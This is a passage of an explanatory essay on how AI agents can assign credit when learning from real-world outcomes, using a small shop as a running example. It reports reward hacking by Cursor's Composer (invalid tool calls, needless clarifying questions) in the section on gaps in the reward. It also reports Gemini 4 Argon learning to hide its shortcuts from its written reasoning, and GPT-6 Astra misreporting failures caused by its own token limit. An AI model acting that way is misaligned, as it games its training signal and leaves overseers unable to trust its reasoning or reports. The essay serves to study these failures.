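| Someone can check the outcome | All training on outcome rewards | Profit is easy to check, but reputation isn't |
| Other people don't react to the change | Comparisons between customers, difference rewards | Rivals match price cuts |

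Some of these failures only add noise, which more data can reduce. Others bias the estimate, and more data makes it look more certain without correcting the bias.

### A quarter that happens only once

Reruns give the strongest evidence of credit, but the shop's developer can restore only the agent's own files. The usual substitute is a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation. Opponents behaved differently from race to race, but the controls, physics and goal stayed the same, so the developers could deploy a fixed policy.

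Customers are harder to simulate than cars. Suppose the shop sells 1,000 mugs a quarter at $20 each, and each mug costs it $12. The agent considers raising the price to $21. If simulated customers buy 2% fewer mugs, profit rises from $8,000 to $8,820 in the simulation. But if real customers buy 15% fewer, profit drops to $7,650. Simulating a million quarters would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A small test on real customers could correct the simulated response to prices, though the developer would need a separate test for each kind of behavior that matters.

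Without resets, the agent could still learn from repeated attempts, as in GRPO. But the shop gets one attempt at each quarter, and an owner with 16 shops would be comparing different customers in different places. A more promising approach is to treat the agent's dealings with each customer as a separate attempt, since the shop may have thousands of customers within the quarter. Large companies have tested this idea on adverts, with far more customers than the shop will have.

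### What advertising experiments can measure

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 field experiments with large US retailers and brokerages, covering $2.8 million of digital advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. Chance determined who saw the adverts, so confounding wasn't a problem, but the results were still very imprecise. The median confidence interval for the return on investment (profit after the advert's cost, divided by that cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit.

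The reason is that individual customers' spending varies enormously. In an earlier version of the study, Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, worked through a typical retail campaign. It cost $0.14 per person, and the retailer kept half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the adverts had to raise sales by $0.35 per person. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. The share of the variation in sales that such a campaign explains is

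$$R^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.35}{75}\right)^2 \approx 0.0000054 .$$

The table shows how well an experiment could measure this campaign if half the people saw the adverts. The chances of detection for the two smaller experiments come from Lewis and Rao, and the other figures follow from their numbers.

| People in the experiment | Chance of detecting any effect | Typical 95% interval for a true return of 25% |
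|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 26% | −210% to +260% |
| 2 million | About 95% | −49% to +99% |
| 200 million | Almost 100% | +18% to +32% |

With 2 million people, the retailer would almost certainly learn that the adverts had some effect but not whether they were profitable. Of the 25 actual experiments, only 10 had enough statistical power to detect any effect, and only 3 could distinguish a return of 0% from one of 50%, according to the World Bank's summary of the working paper.

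Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. An advert for an unknown shop might double its sales, which would be much easier to detect than a 5% increase. But the shop has far fewer customers to learn from, and most of its decisions probably have smaller effects than its first advertising campaign.

Without randomization, estimates of an advert's effect are biased as well as noisy, because companies aim adverts at people who are likely to buy anyway. Suppose an advert costs half a cent per person and a sale brings in $30 of profit, so that the advert breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the targeted people already buy at a rate of 1.1% instead of the usual 1%, the difference is one person in 1,000, which is six times the advert's effect. Lewis and Rao calculate a factor of 600 for targeted people who are 10% more likely to buy, but this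 is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points, which would be very strong targeting.

Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably remove this bias, even with detailed data. Researchers later took a large set of randomized advertising tests at Facebook and estimated the effects again with two methods that don't use the randomization. Propensity score matching compares people who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advert. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the advert and who responds, then looks for a link between the two that the predictions miss. The table gives the median increase in each outcome:

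| Outcome | Randomized test | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps toward a purchase | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was the better of the two, but its median estimate for the final steps was still almost five times too high. The researchers suggested that such methods may not work until advertising platforms record the details of each ad auction.

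The shop's agent would face the same problem. Its developer can log everything the agent knew when it bought an advert, but the platform then chooses who sees the advert, using data the shop never receives. Comparisons between customers who saw the advert and those who didn't would therefore be confounded. The agent could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which weeks or regions to advertise in, but that would leave far fewer units to compare.

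### Why old logs do not rescue long runs

A shop that has operated for years has plenty of old records, and there is a standard way to use them to evaluate a new agent. It gives more weight to past runs in which the old agent happened to act as the new one would. If $\mu$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one, the estimated value of the new policy from $n$ logged runs is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, R(\tau_i), \qquad W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)} .$$

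$W$ is called an importance weight. As with REINFORCE, the environment's probabilities drop out, so the estimate doesn't require a model of the customers. If exchangeability and positivity hold, the estimate is right on average.

The difficulty is that a run's weight is a product of ratios, one per step, each dividing the new agent's probability of the chosen action by the old agent's. Suppose the old agent chose between two options with equal probability at every step, and the new agent picks one of them 66% of the time. Each ratio is then 1.32 or 0.68. The ratios average 1, and their squares average about 1.1. Over $T$ steps, the squared weight averages about $1.1^T$, so $n$ logged runs are roughly as informative as $n/1.1^T$ runs by the new agent.

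| Steps in a run | Second moment of the weight | Logged runs worth about one new run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 446 | 446 |
| 100 | 13,781 | About 13,800 |
| 1,000 | $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ | More than anyone could collect |

A typical run of 100 steps includes each option 50 times and gets a weight of 0.005. The average weight is 1 because a few rare runs have very large weights, and an ordinary log probably contains none of them. If every quarter earned about $10,000, the typical weighted profit would be about $52. Dividing by the sum of the weights would correct the estimate's scale, but it would still depend mostly on a handful of runs.

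Two versions of a language model usually differ by much more than this. If each token contributed a second moment of 1.01, a 200-token email would have a second moment of 7.3. The new model may also write emails that the old one would almost never have written, in which case the log contains nothing comparable.

Developers often cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but pulls the estimate toward the old agent's results. They can also weight individual states instead of whole runs. This avoids the long product but works only if different runs pass through the same situations. Old logs work much better for the narrower question of what would have happened if the agent had changed one action and then continued as before. The weight then contains only one ratio, so 1,000 logged runs are worth about 900. The estimate still includes all the ordinary noise in the quarter's profit.

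### Results that arrive late

Scoring a whole attempt requires someone to decide when it is over. Suppose an advert costs $300 and brings in $200 of profit this quarter and $250 the next. Its credit is −$100 if the owner stops counting after the first quarter and +$150 after the second. Discounting replaces the fixed cutoff with a gradual one. Gazi and colleagues explain that a discount factor $\gamma$ is equivalent to continuing after each step with probability $\gamma$, which gives an effective length of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If each step is a day, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 days, slightly more than a quarter.

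Missing results can also make recent actions look better than they are. Suppose customers return 8% of mugs from either of two suppliers, but half of the returns take more than a month. If the agent switches supplier two weeks before the quarter ends, the new mugs will seem more reliable only because customers have had less time to return them. Counting only returns made within 14 days of delivery would make the comparison fair, but it would miss any defect that takes longer to appear.

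Early results can help forecast the late ones. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term results, called proxies, into one forecast of the long-term outcome. They called it a surrogate index. If $Y$ is the long-term outcome, $S$ the proxies and $X$ a person's background, the index is

$$h(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,],$$

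which the analyst estimates from people whose long-term outcomes are already known. In a new randomized test of action $A$, the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \mathbb{E}[\,h(S,X) \mid A=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h(S,X) \mid A=0\,].$$

Suppose old records show that customers who buy again within a month bring in $60 over the year, and the rest bring in $20. The agent sends a thank-you note to a random half of its new customers. Within a month, 30% of those who got the note buy again, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The old records then predict average yearly revenue of $32 per customer with the note and $28 without it, so after one month the note appears to be worth $4 per customer over the year.

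Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment during the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the program.

The method depends on an assumption called surrogacy, written $Y \perp A \mid S, X$. Once we know a customer's early results and background, knowing whether they received the note must not improve our prediction of the year's profit. For this to hold, all of the note's effect on profit has to pass through the proxies. A discount coupon could easily violate the assumption. If it persuades customers to buy this month instead of next, it raises early repeat purchases from 20% to 30%, as the note did, and the index again gives +$4. But the customers buy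 nothing extra over the year, and the shop has given away the discount.

Surrogacy can fail even if the note affects profit only by prompting an early purchase. In the old records, customers who bought again quickly may have been worth $60 mainly because they already liked the shop. Those who buy again only because of the note may be less loyal and worth perhaps $35. Loyalty is a confounder, and recording it as part of $X$ would fix the problem, but the shop can observe it only indirectly.

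Using several proxies makes surrogacy more plausible, because an effect that bypasses one of them may show up in another. The owner can also follow some customers for the full year and compare what they spend with the forecast. This check matters most if the agent trains on the index, because training would favor actions that, like the coupon, raise the forecast but not the profit.

### A world that changes and reacts

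A surrogate index also assumes that early purchases predict later ones as they did before. Critics, hindsight models and old logs depend on similar stability. Gazi and colleagues describe changing environments and limited interaction as the two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning in practice. They note that in digital health, a few years can change both what an app measures and how those measurements relate to a patient's health. The shop's environment can change within weeks, as holidays pass or a supplier raises its prices.

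Using only recent data helps the owner keep up with a changing market, but it makes the estimates noisier. An estimate based on the last 10 weeks has a standard error about 2.2 times as large as one based on 50 weeks. When effects are as small as those in the advertising experiments, the owner may have to choose between a precise estimate for last year's market and an estimate for this month's that is too noisy to be of much use.

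The agent's actions can also change the world. Suppose it offers a lower price to a random half of a shop's customers for a week and earns an extra $100. When it extends the offer to everyone, a rival notices and matches the price, and the gain disappears. The test correctly measured the discount's effect while the rival hadn't noticed it, but didn't predict the effect of offering it to everyone.

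Customers can affect each other's results too. Suppose a shop has 100 mugs in stock and 200 interested customers, half of whom would buy one without a reminder. The agent sends a reminder to 100 of the customers, and 75 of those order before anyone else. The other 100 customers buy the remaining 25 mugs. The reminder appears to raise the purchase rate from 25% to 75%, but the shop would have sold all 100 mugs without it.

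A better comparison would alternate whole weeks with and without reminders, or randomize whole regions, so that customers competing for the same stock get the same treatment. This makes the sample much smaller, since a quarter has only 13 weeks. Such a comparison also doesn't help when the reaction builds up slowly, as when rivals learn to expect a sale every other week. Methods for language-model agents rarely address reactions of any kind. In Zhang's audit of 42 methods, 19 addressed limits on replay, but only 7 addressed how one agent's actions change what other agents do.

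### Randomizing many small decisions

Some designs assign credit reliably outside a simulator, and mobile health offers the clearest examples. Gazi and colleagues describe phone apps that decide when to send a health prompt, using information such as heart rate or self-reported stress. In a micro-randomized trial, the app makes this decision at random, repeatedly for the same person, so each decision is a small experiment. Researchers compare what happened shortly after a prompt with what happened when the app sent none.

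Predrag Klasnja and colleagues reported one such trial in 2019, of a walking app called HeartSteps. It followed 44 adults for six weeks, with up to five decisions per person per day, or up to 9,240 in total. A suggestion to move increased steps in the next half hour by 14% on average, although the evidence for this average effect was borderline ($p = 0.06$). The increase was 66% at the start of the trial and then faded. A single average over the six weeks would have hidden this change, and a policy based on the first week would have sent too many suggestions later.

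Randomizing actions ensures exchangeability and positivity, which ordinary logs often lack. It also needs no resets, because it uses many comparable moments instead of repeated attempts at the same one.

The shop's agent could use the same design for reminders to customers who leave without completing an order. Suppose a reminder raises the share who complete it from 20% to 25%, and each sale brings in $20 of profit. With the sample-size formula for comparing success rates, the agent would need about 2,180 customers to detect the difference reliably. The cost depends on how it divides them:

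| Share of customers who get a reminder | Customers needed | Profit lost by withholding reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,180 | About $1,090 |
| 90% | 5,670 | About $570 |

Withholding the reminder from fewer customers halves the cost but makes the test take 2.6 times as long. With 200 unfinished orders a quarter, even the faster version would take almost three years, and customers' habits might change before it finished.

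Gazi and colleagues warn that badly timed prompts can burden people or lead them to stop using a system, and someone who deletes a health app provides no more data. The trial also measures mainly short-term effects. If reminders gradually annoy customers, each one may appear to work even as the shop loses its regulars. To measure this loss, the agent would have to keep each customer on one reminder policy for months, which would leave it with one experiment per customer instead of hundreds.

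The design works best for decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and easy to reverse. It can't assign credit for signing a two-year supply contract, because the agent signs it only once. Gazi and colleagues recommend a longer cycle in which an agent learns during one deployment, people analyze the data afterwards, and the developers redesign the agent for the next. Knowledge builds up across deployments, but this takes months or years and relies on people to judge which lessons still apply.

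### Work that is hard to check

The shop at least has a profit figure, but much other open-ended work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, has no automatic check, so developers have less to train on. If weak credit signals hold agents back, we would expect agents to do worse on such work than on tasks with checkable answers.

Recent evidence fits that prediction. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular work at the research group Epoch AI and graded them by the standards the group applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported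 those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This is a credit assignment error, because the agent attributed to those models failures that its own token limit had caused.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores therefore do not capture something that matters for this work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected AI research papers written by leading agents.

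Other explanations fit these results just as well. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. Either practice would make agents look better on benchmarks than in real work, even if credit assignment were perfect. The employee standard is also demanding, because work that meets 65% of the requirements still fails. And an agent may never have tried the kind of research plan an expert would choose, in which case the problem is exploration.

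Being able to measure the result doesn't seem to be enough for agents to match human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new machine-learning technique and compared the measured gains with those of a recent technique developed by human researchers. The agents achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. They may have lacked good ideas, or enough affordable attempts to find out which of their choices had helped.

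It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The best average score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, which is rapid progress if the tasks and grading stayed the same. Training two copies of a model on the same open-ended tasks, with the same human grades for the finished work, would test the credit explanation more directly. One copy would get only one score per attempt, while the other would also get credit for individual actions from randomized comparisons. If the second copy improved much more, weak credit signals would be a likely cause of the gap. If both improved equally, the main shortage would be of graded open-ended work, which takes people far longer to produce than an automatic check.

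## Learning from the outcomes of deployed agents

Little open-ended work is graded, but deployed agents produce results all the time, such as when a customer returns a mug or a programmer deletes the code an agent wrote. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn mainly from such results. They expect future agents to learn over long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurements such as a person's heart rate or a shop's profit.

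Silver and Sutton object to what they call "human prejudgement", in which a person scores an action before anyone knows its outcome. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. MONA has the same limit because it relies on an overseer's forecasts, but it protects against reward hacking. Which approach works better depends on whether the overseer's forecasts or the measured rewards are further from what people want.

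Silver and Sutton also want agents to take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm at first, if they contribute to later success. Learning to do so requires credit assignment over long delays. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of their main examples, doesn't test this. They date the new era to 2024 and AlphaProof, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning from continual interaction with a formal proving system, which checks proofs reliably, and it could attempt a problem any number of times. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton leave open which observations should become rewards, which should take priority when two conflict, and how later evidence should revise what an agent has learned.

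### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, already trains on real consequences. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. It is fairly easy to simulate the computer but much harder to simulate the person directing the agent. Cursor therefore trains its agent, Composer, on the reactions of its users, in a repeating cycle:

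1. The software collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit those rewards.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to catch serious regressions.
4. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the training data close to the current model's behavior, which avoids most of the problems with old logs. The rewards are still so noisy that each update requires a large batch.

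Cursor measured the improvement to Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give margins of error, but it probably has enough users to measure such small changes. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before the improvement, and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 7,300 independent edits per version to detect the difference.

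An A/B test assigns credit to a whole model. It can show that the new version produced more edits that lasted, but not which of its changes in behavior was responsible, let alone which action caused a particular edit to last. To learn that, Cursor would have to vary one action at a time in otherwise similar conversations.

The feedback also arrives within about an hour of a suggested edit. An edit that is still in place after that hour may contain a bug that appears six months later, so its retention is a short-term proxy with the same weakness as a surrogate index. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, they will work for several hours between users' replies. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Each judgment would also cover many more actions, which would make it harder to divide the credit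 among them.

### Two gaps in the reward

Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without writing better code. In the first case, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

For example, suppose an edit earns a reward of 1 if the user keeps it and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is the average reward across all tasks, 0.8. A discarded example has no effect on training, which is equivalent to giving it a score of zero.

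| Task | Average score for attempting an edit | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (users keep 95% of edits) | +0.15 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Hard (users keep 30% of edits) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.8 |

On hard tasks, training makes attempted edits less likely. Action probabilities add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, which makes them the worst choice in both rows. A baseline for each task, as in GRPO, would also have removed most of the incentive in this example, because the average attempt at a hard task would score zero. But GRPO needs several scored attempts at the same task, and a user normally judges only one.

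In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Penalizing every question would have been a mistake, because some are useful. A question deserves credit if the answer leads to a better edit, with a deduction for the user's time. A quirk in Cursor's reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

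Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in deployment than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain, so each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice soon, but user complaints offer less protection against code that satisfies the user at first and is hard to maintain later.

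### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google had a related problem during training, before any users were involved. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

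During training, Gemini 4 Argon mostly learned not to mention the shortcuts it took. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

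In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. However, the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Engineers diagnosing a failure often rely on the agent's written reasoning to find the step where it went wrong. Training that discourages the agent from mentioning its shortcuts removes this evidence but leaves the shortcuts in place. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

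### One evaluated attempt per task

Cursor can average over a very large number of users, but a company that runs its own small assistant may get only one judgment on each piece of work. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built a test called DEAL to study this situation. It contains a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, such as turning spreadsheets into a formatted report. The agent attempts each task once. A language model playing the user then checks the result against hidden criteria and returns a score and a comment.

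Tan and colleagues trained an agent on these single attempts and found what they call an exploration bottleneck. Even if the user scores a poor report accurately, the agent still hasn't seen a better one to learn from, and no method of dividing credit among its actions can supply one.

The proposed remedy, self-rewarded exploration (SRE), saves a copy of the agent's files before each task. After the user responds, the agent uses spare computing time to make seven more attempts, each in a separate copy of those files. A frozen copy of the original model reads the user's feedback and the first attempt, writes a list of criteria, and scores the new attempts against it. The agent then trains on those scores with a method like GRPO.

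SRE leaves the user's score out of the group because the model tends to score more generously than the user. Suppose the user gives the first attempt 0.6, and the seven new attempts deserve 0.4 each but the model gives them 0.7. If all eight scores were in one group, training would treat the best attempt as the worst. When the seven are compared only with each other, any inflation they share cancels out.

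Extra attempts help if the agent finds enough better work to make up for mistakes in scoring. Let $C_K$ be the gap between the best possible score and the expected score of the best of $K$ attempts. If each self-score is within $\epsilon$ of the true score, apart from the shared offset, then picking the attempt with the highest self-score is better on average than making one attempt whenever

$$C_1 - C_K > 2\epsilon .$$

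Suppose an attempt's correct score is 0.8 one time in five and 0.2 otherwise. A single attempt averages 0.32 and the best of seven averages 0.67, a gain of 0.35, so the condition holds if scoring errors stay below about 0.17. Tan and colleagues also prove that small scoring errors cause only small errors in the training update, but their proof doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all seven attempts are almost equally good, this division can turn small scoring errors into large updates.

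The table shows results for a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. The gain during use is the average improvement over an agent that does the same stream of tasks but never learns. The final score covers 200 new tasks of each kind.

| Method | Research: gain during use | Research: final score | Office: gain during use | Office: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill (writes reusable skills) | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
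| CASCADE (retrieves successful past cases) | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| Training on the single attempts | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE did best throughout, although its final lead over CASCADE on office tasks was small. Training on single attempts also worked fairly well on research tasks, so the bottleneck slows learning but doesn't stop it. Doubling the number of updates from single attempts, to match SRE's training computation, didn't close the gap.

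It is less clear how much the user's feedback contributed. In one test, SRE trained for 20 steps with feedback that was misleading 80% of the time. It still beat both the untrained model and a version of SRE whose criteria came from the task description alone. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from showing the scoring model a completed attempt, regardless of the user's feedback.

SRE also gives each attempt a single score, so it doesn't identify which actions mattered. Tan and colleagues leave assigning credit more finely to future work. SRE also works only when the starting point can be saved, so it can't be used for most of the shop's dealings with customers.

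### Credit in words

An agent can also assign credit by reading the record of an attempt, deciding what made the difference and writing a lesson, such as "If a customer reports a broken mug, offer a replacement before asking for a photo." This lesson is more specific than a score because it includes an action, an alternative and a situation. But unless someone tests it, it is only a model-based guess about what caused the outcome.

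Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such lessons on simulated customer service at a bank. The agent had to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents, and a task succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times, with a new simulated conversation each time. The model's weights never changed, but after each conversation the agent wrote a lesson to a memory that it could search later.

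The agent learned from one of two kinds of feedback. A verdict said only whether the task had succeeded. A correction also gave the right sequence of actions after each failure. Success rates are averages over all four attempts:

| Model | Feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 32 |
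| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 62 |

Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections it solved 22 of these at least once, but with verdicts only 5. The difference makes sense because a verdict carries at most one bit of information. If exactly one of eight decisions caused a failure, identifying it takes three bits, so even a perfectly designed series of yes-or-no tests would need three attempts. A correction can locate the mistake at once. In this experiment, software did much of the credit assignment for the agent by comparing its actions with the correct ones and giving it the differences.

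The one advantage of verdicts was consistency. After Mistral Large solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. With verdicts, it could save only solutions it had found itself. Corrections helped it solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, but it may have applied those lessons less reliably.

The results show that lessons help when the same task returns, but they show little transfer to different tasks. When the agent first reached the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its success rate on first attempts was close to that of the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

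### Training on lessons

A growing memory takes up space in the prompt, and the agent may fail to look up the right lesson. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the lessons into the model. The experiments used small versions of two games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, with the rules removed from the instructions. The model received no scores and had to infer the rules from text, such as a message that it had hit a wall.

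The model first writes lessons from a series of games, adding to its earlier list each time. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, then gets these lessons in its prompt, while the model being trained doesn't. Training makes the two behave alike by minimizing the average of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, q_j)$$

over many game situations and responses. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a response by the model being trained. $p_j$ is that model's probability distribution for token $j$, given the game and the response so far, and $q_j$ is the teacher's distribution, given the same text and the lessons.

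In effect, each token's credit is the logarithm of the factor by which the lessons change its probability. A move whose probability rises from 20% to 60% with the lessons gets a credit of $\ln 3 \approx +1.10$, and one whose probability falls from 80% to 40% gets $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. HCAPO works similarly but shows the model a successful ending instead of lessons. In both methods, the quality of the credit depends on how well the model judges what the added text implies.

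Lessons worked much better than the raw records of past games. The table gives success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban:

| What the model learned from | Added to the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | – |
| Raw records | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Written lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |

The raw records contain everything the lessons were based on, so the gain comes from selecting and interpreting the evidence. The games are very small, however, with a 6-by-6 grid and one box in Sokoban. Their rules also never change, so a true lesson about walls won't become outdated the way a lesson about a supplier might.

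A model may also benefit more from its own lessons than from a stronger model's. On Frozen Lake, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on its own lessons, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a 4-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may be beyond the smaller one's abilities.

Tablan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with a finished memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% while building its own. But the 17.0% includes first attempts, when its memory contained little of use. On the fourth attempt it solved 23 of 97 tasks (23.7%), so the gap was much smaller. The bank's lessons also stated rules that either model could follow, whereas the game lessons may have described strategies that require more skill.

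### Why false lessons persist

An agent that acts on a false lesson often stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. In the earlier example, the shop's agent switches to a cheaper supplier that delivers 95% of the time. The switch is worth $375 a quarter on average, but the supplier has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten quarters. If the agent responds to a failure by writing "Never use this supplier", it will lose $375 a quarter on average for as long as it follows that lesson, and it won't see the successful deliveries that would prove the lesson wrong.

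An agent can also go on overestimating an action's benefit. An agent that advertises mainly during holidays might conclude that adverts add $500 a week when the true figure is $50. If it then advertises every week, it will log no new weeks without adverts, which it would need to correct the estimate.

Tablan and colleagues built in several safeguards. The agent can write to memory only after a conversation has ended, so it doesn't save a guess it made partway through. If it learns only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but not what it should have done instead, because it has no evidence that the alternative would work. This rule doesn't prevent false lessons such as "Never use this supplier." The agent also rates the lessons it retrieves, and the memory ranks better-rated lessons higher. Other processes remove outdated lessons and resolve conflicts between lessons.

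Every verdict and correction in the experiment was right, so it didn't test how well these safeguards handle mistaken feedback. One rule might make such mistakes last longer. It forbids the agent to contradict or weaken a lesson based on an owner's correction, so if the correction were wrong, the agent could only add a separate note about the conflict. The memory also counts a repeated lesson as further support for the original, but the repeat isn't independent evidence if the agent wrote it after reading and following the original.

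Dong and colleagues use fewer safeguards. They don't check lessons against correct answers or select the best ones, and the model reads its earlier lessons when writing new ones, so one mistake could affect later lessons. They generate ten sets of lessons and choose among them at random during training, which limits the influence of a mistake in any one set, but a mistake that appears in all ten would still end up in the weights. Removing it would require further training or a return to an older version of the model, whereas an engineer can delete a sentence from a written memory.

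A lesson could be tested directly by hiding it from the agent in a random half of the cases where it applies and comparing the results. This treats following the lesson as an action and measures its average effect. Detecting a 10-point improvement on a 50% success rate takes about 784 cases, by the earlier sample-size calculation. A popular coding tool might collect that many quickly for a common lesson, but most of the shop's lessons would never come up that often. The owner could instead give each lesson an expiry date, after which the agent retries the action it had been avoiding when a failure would do little harm.
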